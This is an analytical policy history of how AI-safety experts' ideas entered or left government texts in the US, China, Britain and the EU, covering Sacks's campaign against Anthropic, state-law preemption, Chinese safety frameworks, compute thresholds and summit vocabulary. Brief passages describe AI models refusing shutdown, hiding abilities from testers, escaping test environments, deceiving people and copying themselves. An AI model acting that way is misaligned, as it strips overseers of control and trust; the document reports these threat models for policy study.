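Because he believed in the race, Sacks also opposed Biden's last major AI measure, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. He thought it pushed the Gulf states towards China, and the administration dropped it in May. Many of the experts wanted tight limits on chips, partly because chips are easier to control than software, and Sacks accused them of posing as China hawks to win over Republicans. The administration's record on China was mixed. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Sacks's side argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American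 technology.

Sacks also distrusted regulation itself. He called a government that used AI to control its citizens the "single greatest dystopian risk". He pointed to the Google image generator that had drawn George Washington as a black man, and said Biden's order would have made developers build left-wing values into their models. The order addressed discrimination but did not specify which values models should express.

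Sacks's most damaging charge was that a small, funded network had deliberately frightened the public. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy funded many of the groups that warned about AI, and that its former head, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. He also noted that Kelly, the safety institute's former director, and Tarun Chhabra, a senior Biden adviser, had gone to work for Anthropic. Sacks said these people wanted "global compute governance", in which national and international bodies would control access to computing power.

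In October he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture means a company shapes rules to suit itself, in this case by burdening smaller rivals. In November he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, 2025). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and culture who had mapped hundreds of organisations. She traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest.

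### The network's reply

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it believed in technological progress and funded nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognised. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had found the Gladstone report unconvincing, answered the podcast point by point in *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*. He pointed out that Anthropic was trying to build very powerful AI, wanted America to stay ahead of China and had never called for a pause. The company had also declined to endorse a California safety bill after getting much of it softened. He added that technology investors and Meta spent far more on lobbying than everyone worried about catastrophe combined.

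Anthropic was conciliatory. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei (2025) said in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that he strongly agreed with Vance's recent comments on AI.

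Most of the connections that Sacks listed are real, and such a concentrated group of donors deserves scrutiny, but these connections do not show that the warnings were insincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. Hinton and Bengio had also warned of the same dangers, and they had no company to promote.

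The claim that the money created public distrust is even weaker. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the billionaires' main subjects.

Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, and Anthropic published its main research on biological weapons in July. These dates cast doubt on what Sacks told the podcast, that Anthropic had interested Sunak in AI safety with a claim about biological weapons that turned out to be false. Anthropic may have raised the subject privately before July.

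### The fight over state laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the states were writing their own. In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace them. Supporters said fifty different sets of rules would cripple start-ups and help China. The House passed the bill by a single vote.

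People who agreed on little else opposed the moratorium. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who did not want Washington to take away their powers. Child safety groups wanted to keep laws on chatbots and faked sexual images. Musicians in Nashville wanted to protect a Tennessee law against cloning their voices. Populists on the right, such as Senator Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon, distrusted the technology companies. Amodei wanted some rules before AI transformed the economy, and compared the task to steering a train that nobody could stop. Organisations close to the experts, including the Future of Life Institute, lobbied against it too.

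Mowshowitz expected the provision to violate the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of budget bills in the Senate. Ted Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, avoided this by making the moratorium a condition for receiving some federal broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn decided that the exceptions were too weak, abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate adopted her amendment by 99 to 1, and Cruz voted for it.

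The margin is weak evidence of the experts' strength, because senators who had supported the moratorium joined the majority once it was clear that it would fail. Blackburn played the decisive role, and her concerns were children and musicians. Albergotti had already written that Anthropic's lobbying would probably not make much difference, and Mowshowitz quoted the passage and agreed. The experts' organisations could hardly have won alone, and the coalition to which they contributed arguments and staff would probably have won without them.

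Three weeks after the vote, the administration tried again, proposing in its action plan to withhold AI funds from states with "burdensome" rules while promising not to interfere with "prudent laws". Sacks's October post also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". That is hard to believe, since state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and most had nothing to do with catastrophic risks. California did pass a law on frontier models that September, with Anthropic's support. In the autumn, Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill and failed again.

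On 11 December Trump turned to an executive order, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the commerce secretary to list the most onerous laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list could lose broadband money. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a federal law that would override state rules but spare those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The child safety groups had won a concession even from the president, while laws on catastrophic risk got no exemption. Trump singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism.

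An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to win in court. At the end of 2025, every state AI law was still as valid as it had been before Trump signed the order.

### People, vocabulary and function

The experts lost their people in government faster than they lost anything else. Chhabra and Buchanan left the White House with Biden, as a president's advisers normally do, and Kelly left the institute in February. The bigger change was in who replaced them, since Sacks regarded the whole network as hostile. He told the podcast that its members needed to be "Loomered", a reference to Laura Loomer, an activist who had urged Trump to dismiss officials she considered disloyal. Anthropic angered the administration further by hiring Kelly and Chhabra and taking on Buchanan as an adviser, according to a Semafor report that Mowshowitz describes.

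Congress was more open. On 2 December a Republican-chaired Senate subcommittee heard from Chhabra, by then Anthropic's head of national security. But his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), was about competition with China. He had kept his access as a company executive and a specialist in the subject the administration cared about most.

Observers disagreed about how much the center's new name mattered. Paulo Carvao of Harvard saw "a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness (Carvao (2025)). In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, MacKenzie said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Both were partly right, because officials had stopped talking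 about "safety" and catastrophe but still used "frontier", "evaluation" and "control", usually alongside "national security".

The government lost its only compulsory source of information about frontier models but kept its voluntary one. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses in their products that the center's testers had helped them find. The center also published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and concluded that they were less capable and easier to hijack than American ones. Testing therefore outlasted many of the people who had introduced it and the reasons they had given for it, much as Haas expected of established routines.

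The center's work still depended on the companies' consent and the president's interest. By November 2026, after another name change, it had an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

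## Did Chinese scientists gain access while Western ones lost it?

In February 2025, the month Elizabeth Kelly left the American safety institute, a group of prominent Chinese AI experts launched a Chinese counterpart alongside the Paris summit. Some of them had signed the same warnings as Hinton and Bengio. The group gained influence in Beijing over the next two years, just after Western experts had lost it in Washington, but some of its members had been advising the Chinese government since before ChatGPT. Officials also adopted the group's language much more readily than rules that would make companies act on it.

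### How scientists reach Chinese policymakers

Chinese company heads seldom try to shape public debates about policy, as Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*. Academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when developing policy. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps academics' research close to national goals. Both studies come from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

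The science ministry has an expert committee on AI governance. The Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders, holds study sessions where a specialist lectures them. Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory, led the first one on AI. Other scientists work at state academies, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, or at institutes attached to ministries. One of these, CAICT, runs voluntary safety tests on companies' models and publishes the results, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Another committee, TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, so its advice is probably the most likely to become mandatory for companies.

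Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University and China's only Turing Award winner, is the most eminent of the Chinese experts. President Xi Jinping wrote him a public letter of praise in 2024, but the Carnegie profile of him mentions no government post. At a conference in Shanghai that July, Yao said of AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who runs an institute at Tsinghua, is also an academic rather than an official.

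Xue Lan and Zeng Yi both have official roles. Xue, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, has chaired a science ministry committee and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance and directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. He signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

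### From an ethics committee to Bletchley

In September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT's release, Xue's committee published six ethical norms for AI, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". These norms have the clearest link to a named scientist of any official Chinese text on AI risk, but they were only guidance from one ministry's advisers. The same year, Gao co-wrote a paper arguing that an AI system able to keep improving itself would lead to catastrophe unless people took countermeasures, though by 2024 he was describing such systems as a distant possibility.

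After ChatGPT's release, more Chinese scientists spoke up about AI safety, often together with foreign colleagues. In an October 2023 paper, Yao and Xue joined Hinton and Bengio in urging large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Later that month, Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers that Yao helps convene.

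At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants recommended red lines that developers of frontier AI should not cross. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, was among those who signed, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to make the safety promises at the Seoul summit. The dialogues may well have influenced him, but they did not bind any government, because the participants signed as individuals.

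Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, introduced in October 2023, also called for AI to remain always under human control. Sheehan thinks this wording echoes the 2021 norms. If so, it had passed from a ministry's advisers to the president in two years. A few weeks later, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and former AI researcher, represented China at Bletchley, where it signed the Declaration. The signature is weak evidence of what the scientists had achieved, because Chinese officials had often worried about being left out of international decisions on AI and so had a reason to sign anyway.

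Chinese safety research was also growing. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety, many of them from 11 research groups. Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise. It takes part in many of the events it reports on. Ng helped write Bengio's international report, and Concordia hosts a safety forum at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference and worked on a risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory. Concordia's record is unusually detailed, but it has an interest in showing that the field is growing and that officials are listening.

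### What did the party mean by "safety"?

In July 2024 the party's leaders held their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. The official English version of their decision includes a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word is *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. Officials use it for keeping AI under human control, protecting against hackers, and keeping politically sensitive material out of a chatbot's answers, so the promise could mean more censorship.

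Sheehan thinks the sentence on AI oversight was not about AI-generated content, judging by its place in the document. The leaders put it in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological threats, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Later commentary was less clear. An official explanation mentioned AI's risks to jobs, privacy and international relations, while a senior official from Jiangsu Province wrote in the party's newspaper about keeping general-purpose models controllable. The leaders did not specify which dangers they meant or what form the oversight would take.

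Yao and Zhang had publicly called for a Chinese safety institute in speeches earlier that month, according to ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* But party documents of this importance usually take months to draft, so the speeches probably came too late to affect the text. Neither Carnegie study identifies a scientist who proposed the sentence.

### A framework with annual updates

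On 9 September 2024 the standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to put Xi's initiative into practice. The framework could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with people for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes this as China's first explicit official scenario of losing control of AI.

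A year later the committee published a second version that listed nearly thirty risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the additions. The drafters warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. To prevent loss of control, they wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" to stop a system in an emergency. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, they also graded risks on a five-step scale from low to "extremely serious".

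Neither version is binding. The second version's acknowledgments list government technical bodies, laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, so the evidence links it more to institutions than to Yao or Xue. But Chinese regulators can turn such guidance into standards quickly. TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed only four months after the first version. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were among those that had taken effect by October 2025, but the internet regulator had cared about labelling since before ChatGPT.

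### A safety institute without staff

The scientists' role is much easier to trace in the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute after hearing from the physicist Max Tegmark. Yao and Zhang made their appeal the next month, and in September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations mentioning a Chinese safety research network. Meanwhile, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the official institute, and some set up websites claiming the title.

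The association brings together Tsinghua, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, Zeng's colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and others, so the government did not have to choose between them. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had shown that most of these organisations were already doing work like that of the British and American institutes. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a centre at Tsinghua, announced the association in Paris and wrote that it had government support, but she did not say which part of the government supported it.

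At the launch, the association called for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks" and for more spending on safety research. These proposals did not commit any Chinese ministry or company to act. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the association as a loose network without a secretariat. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget, whereas the British institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 people. The association did not test models itself, and its website was only in English. Its name put safety before development in English but reversed the order in Chinese.

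Its members did persuade companies to make safety commitments. An industry alliance under the industry ministry published commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The association took these over in July 2025 and slightly strengthened the parts on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign the new version. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy in other countries too.

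### The Politburo session and what followed

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think Xi's speech there suggests that the people behind the association may be influencing the leadership. Their evidence is the speech's timing and wording, but Chinese officials had other reasons to think about AI that spring. In January, DeepSeek's R1 model had shown that a Chinese company could compete at the frontier. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that one of China's seven top officials also warned against unrestrained AI competition in a speech at Davos that month.

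TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeats the Politburo's list, calling for monitoring, warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. The scientists' idea of human control may have reached the president, but the people who write the standards also adopted the leadership's language. Similar wording alone cannot show who influenced whom.

The scientists' access kept improving in 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, became chair of a new AI safety group within TC260. At its first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou had argued in 2024 that AI research urgently needed to shift towards safety, and he now had a formal role in the body that drafts the standards. But *anquan* means both safety and security, and his four vice-chairs, who include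 people from the police ministry's research institute and China's cyber emergency centre, may have other kinds of it in mind.

In May the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. In July Xi attended the Shanghai conference for the first time and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Xue and Zhou spoke there with Bengio at Concordia AI's forum, which appears in the archive of Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

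The third framework came out on 14 September, after the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic. It has a box on models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers or break out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and may advance beyond people's ability to predict and control it. Like its predecessors, the framework is not law, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, said in an interview that regulators could use it as a standard for judging companies (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

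### Concern, diplomacy or censorship?

Some Western observers think China's interest in AI safety is mostly diplomatic. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicted before a meeting between Trump and Xi that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended narrow talks combined with strict export controls. The association fits this interpretation best. Other countries had initially left China out of their network of safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as a way for China to join international discussions.

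Beijing's conduct in 2026 partly fits the view that it only wants to look responsible abroad. China announced an AI dialogue with the United States as a formal result of a summit in May, while Washington at first issued no matching statement (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). In September the two governments agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence" and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Yet that same month China's foreign ministry dismissed American executives' calls to slow down as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*), which a government concerned only with its image abroad might have avoided.

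Diplomacy also does not explain the frameworks very well. The regulator launched the second one at China's own cybersecurity week, a week before the United Nations General Assembly, which would have been a better place to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the frameworks' main readers are Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. McGuire could still be right about the negotiations, since a government can worry about a danger and also use talks about it to win other concessions.

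Others think the new vocabulary reflects the state's older interest in controlling information. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) criticises the belief, which it attributes partly to Sheehan, that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. China's 2023 rules on generative AI support this reading, since the safety assessments they require are mainly meant to keep politically sensitive content out of the answers.

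Censorship cannot explain everything, however. Circuit breakers and limits on weapons data do little to silence critics, and the plenum treated content separately from public safety. Political control and public safety also overlap. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the party's control, so even an official who cares only about the party has a reason to listen to Yao.

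The evidence of real concern is strongest for the scientists. Yao has repeated his warnings to both Chinese and foreign audiences, and Gao's paper came out before any of the summits. The leaders probably share the concern to a lesser degree. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The third framework calls innovation the first priority and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI *anquan*.

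Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* goes further, arguing that much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policy. That seems right for binding rules. The regulator's new rules on AI companions, which took effect in July 2026, include protections for children, but Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says officials softened other parts of the draft. The May guidance on agents is the closest thing to a binding rule on loss of control. Legal scholars have proposed several general AI laws, and a foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up its research into one.

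## Which of the experts' ideas entered official texts and stayed there?

Five ideas can be traced fairly easily from the experts' papers into government texts: loss of human control over AI, frontier AI, compute thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities, and company safety frameworks with trigger points. A trigger point is a level of AI ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. Officials in Beijing, London and Brussels now all write about loss of control, but only the EU has tied the idea to a law that companies must obey.

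Much of the groundwork dates from May to September 2023. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues including Bengio and Christiano, proposed that developers test their models for abilities such as hacking, deception and help with weapons. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. In September, Anthropic published the first framework with trigger points, with advice from ARC Evals. Loss of control is a much older worry, which Nick Bostrom discussed at length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

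| Idea | Early expert source | Early government text | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Name of the British taskforce, September 2023 | Widely used, but often about leadership instead of danger |
| Compute thresholds | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023, for the figure of 10^26 | British white paper, March 2023, without a figure | In EU law and California's 2025 law; Biden's reporting duty ended in January 2025 |
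| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Companies' pledges to the White House, July 2023 | Routine at the British and American testing bodies; part of the EU's rules |
| Safety frameworks with trigger points | Anthropic and ARC Evals, September 2023 | British requests to companies before Bletchley, autumn 2023 | In the EU's Code and California's 2025 law; voluntary in most other places |
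| Loss of control | Bostrom, 2014 | British AI strategy and Chinese ethical norms, 2021 | In the EU's Code and in British and Chinese policy; missing from the American center's 2025 mission |

### How the compute threshold travelled

Regulators cannot measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, but its developer already knows roughly how much computation it plans to use. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25, operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below Biden's.

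Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the case for thresholds based on training computation in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders have some means of checking it. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler recommended thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out the models that officials should examine more closely.

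The practice of tracking computation came partly from industry. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, showed in *AI and Compute* that the computation in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 operations as an example of a possible cut-off. Alstott gave the Senate the same figure in September, and Biden used it in his executive order in October. After Trump cancelled the order, California's legislators put 10^26 into their 2025 law on frontier models.

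EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, while the American threshold was 10^26. Outsiders estimated GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25, so only the European threshold covered it, though it was one of the best models then on sale. Nobody had found that AI becomes dangerous at either point. Several people could have separately chosen the powers of ten on either side of GPT-4, so a matching figure is weak evidence that one writer copied another.

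Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, criticised such rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better algorithms are a large part of the problem. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would have needed about 4.4 × 10^24 by October 2026, three years and four and a half halvings later. That is less than half the European threshold.

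A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because as companies spend more on training, models that are no longer among the best start to exceed it. Defenders of thresholds reply that better algorithms also help the companies with the most computing power. But a company that finds better methods than its rivals can still build the most capable model without reaching the threshold. The EU's legislators foresaw this and let the Commission change the figure as algorithms improve, so the European threshold should stay useful longer than one that can only be changed by a new law.

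### Loss of control before and after ChatGPT

British politicians had talked about AI catastrophe well before 2023. Ritchie and colleagues recall that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". No policy followed immediately. In 2021, officials proposed future work on catastrophic risks at the end of Britain's National AI Strategy, though their main regulatory concerns were still bias, transparency and jobs. Xue Lan's committee in Beijing called for human control of AI the same year. Two governments therefore had some version of the idea in writing before ChatGPT, and it became more prominent in 2023.

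In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were much more specific. Their statement, which appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes severe risks from models that might "evade human oversight" by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. The ministers also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such models. It is hard to find another text in which so many governments came so close to the experts' account of the danger.

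The statements from Paris and New Delhi do not mention loss of control or human oversight. The idea of loss of control lasted better in documents that specialists drafted. The interim report that Bengio chaired has a section on it, and it stayed in the European Code and in successive versions of the Chinese framework. This fits Haas's claim about official posts. Each summit host starts a new declaration with its own priorities, whereas a standards committee usually revises its last draft.

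### Counting words at four summits

The decline in the experts' vocabulary can be measured by hand-counting words in the leaders' short declarations. The table covers the Bletchley Declaration, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Paris statement as the Prime Minister of Canada published it, and the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The counts leave out titles and lists of signatories, and include whole words only, so "cybersecurity" does not count as "security". In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, "safety" appears 12 times in about 1,135 words, or 10.6 times per 1,000 words.

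| Uses per thousand words (number of uses) | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 10.6 (12) | 11.8 (8) | 5.0 (4) | 0 |
| security | 0.9 (1) | 0 | 0 | 2.2 (2) |
| catastrophic | 0.9 (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| frontier | 7.0 (8) | 2.9 (2) | 0 | 0 |
| innovation | 1.8 (2) | 4.4 (3) | 3.8 (3) | 4.4 (4) |
| Approximate length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 800 | 915 |

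The word "frontier" had disappeared from the summit texts by Paris, and "safety" by New Delhi. The rate at which "innovation" appeared more than doubled between Bletchley and Seoul and then hardly changed, so the French did not start that trend.

In texts this short, however, a single word can noticeably change the rate. One more "frontier" in the Seoul leaders' declaration would have raised its rate by about 1.5. The choice of text matters even more. The leaders in Seoul used "frontier" twice, and their ministers used it 13 times the next day. The ministers never wrote "catastrophic", but they called risks "severe" eight times, so a search for only "catastrophic" would miss their concern.

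Word counts also don't show how a word is used. The Bletchley text uses "security" only once, in "food security", while both uses in the New Delhi text are about AI. Two of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris text refer to the earlier summits. And governments sign declarations that they would not have written themselves. Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which never mentions safety, while its own institute went on testing models for dangerous abilities.

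### From safety to security

The phrase "loss of control" has mostly kept its meaning. European officials and British AI testers who use it today are worried about much the same thing as Bostrom was.

The word "frontier" stayed in official texts, but its meaning changed. Anderljung and colleagues had used it for models that might need regulating. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as "the safe development of frontier AI". In July 2025, Trump used the word for models that America should build first. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), his order for agencies to promote AI exports, states that the United States must lead in developing "frontier AI capabilities".

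The meaning of "superintelligence" has changed even more. Bostrom used it for machines that far surpass people, and wrote a book about why they might be disastrous. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Until there is a narrower definition, the term presumably covers all AI, including spam filters. According to ABC News, the American testing body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that includes one of the experts' most alarming words but still leaves out "safety".

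Government testing of AI models continued after the bodies responsible for it were renamed. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of tests that the company Scale AI published in October 2026 to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The Seoul ministers had listed help with chemical weapons among their severe risks, and Biden's order had covered it too.

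Both the British and the American bodies dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and "security" has spread as a replacement. Roll Call used "AI security center" for the American center in its headline when a House committee advanced a bill on the center in June 2026 (*Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The title of Biden's order included "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy", and governments used the same three adjectives in Seoul and Paris. In New Delhi they wrote "secure, trustworthy and robust", and their declaration does not contain the word "safe".

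"Safety" and "security" overlap, but safety covers harm from any cause, including accidents, while security usually implies an enemy. Weapons and hacking fit easily under either. Bias fits badly under security, and the British institute stopped working on it. Loss of control is in between, because the threat comes from the system itself and can arise without anyone intending it. The British testers kept loss of control in their programme, but Lutnick left it out when he described the American center's mission.

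The openings of two presidential orders show the same narrowing. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register, lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition before national security. Trump's June 2026 order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with praise for American innovation, followed by "new national security considerations".

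The word "security" has probably protected the testers, since few politicians want to cut a programme that checks whether AI systems can help with chemical weapons. Officials can also cite security as a reason for secrecy, as the British testers did when they kept results private, even under their old name. ABC News reports that the center in Washington has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August 2026.

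### Experts or companies?

Company staff helped develop most of these ideas. Shevlane worked at Google DeepMind, and Anderljung had co-authors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government said in a written statement to the UK Parliament about Bletchley that it had encouraged leading frontier companies to publish their safety policies. A minister who used the term "frontier AI" that November could as easily have learned it from a company as from an academic, and some academics and company employees had written papers together.

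The companies also had their own reasons to like this vocabulary. "Frontier" is a flattering name for a product. The leading developers were already running tests and writing frameworks, so official support for both required little extra work from them. A high compute threshold also focused attention on a few firms that could afford to comply.

Cases where the experts and the companies disagreed are therefore better evidence, and there the companies usually got their way. No government imposed a pause, British testers did not get the models' weights, and Biden's order lacked the independent assessors that Alstott had wanted. But ideas with company support could also fail, as when Congress ignored Altman's suggestion of licences.

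The clearest exception is the European Code. The companies complained that its drafters had gone further than the Act, but loss of control and outside testing remained in the final text. The Chinese norms of 2021 are another exception, because American AI companies are very unlikely to have inspired them.

The history of risk thresholds is more typical. In Seoul, ministers planned to work with companies, campaigners and academics to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and only notes the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. The European Code later made written frameworks part of how companies show they obey the law, but each company still proposes its own thresholds.

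## What do budgets, staff and legal powers show?

A government can adopt the experts' vocabulary without spending money, but a testing body needs funding, staff and access to the models. The British institute hardly declined by these measures in 2025. The American one was small from the start, and the EU was still gaining legal powers after the experts had lost their access in Washington.

### What Britain and America spend in a year

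The £100 million Sunak committed in April 2023 was a total, but people often mistake it for an annual budget. In January 2025 TIME compared it with the American institute's annual budget and concluded the British had around ten times as much. Singer and colleagues put British spending at about £50 million a year, which makes the ratio about five to one.

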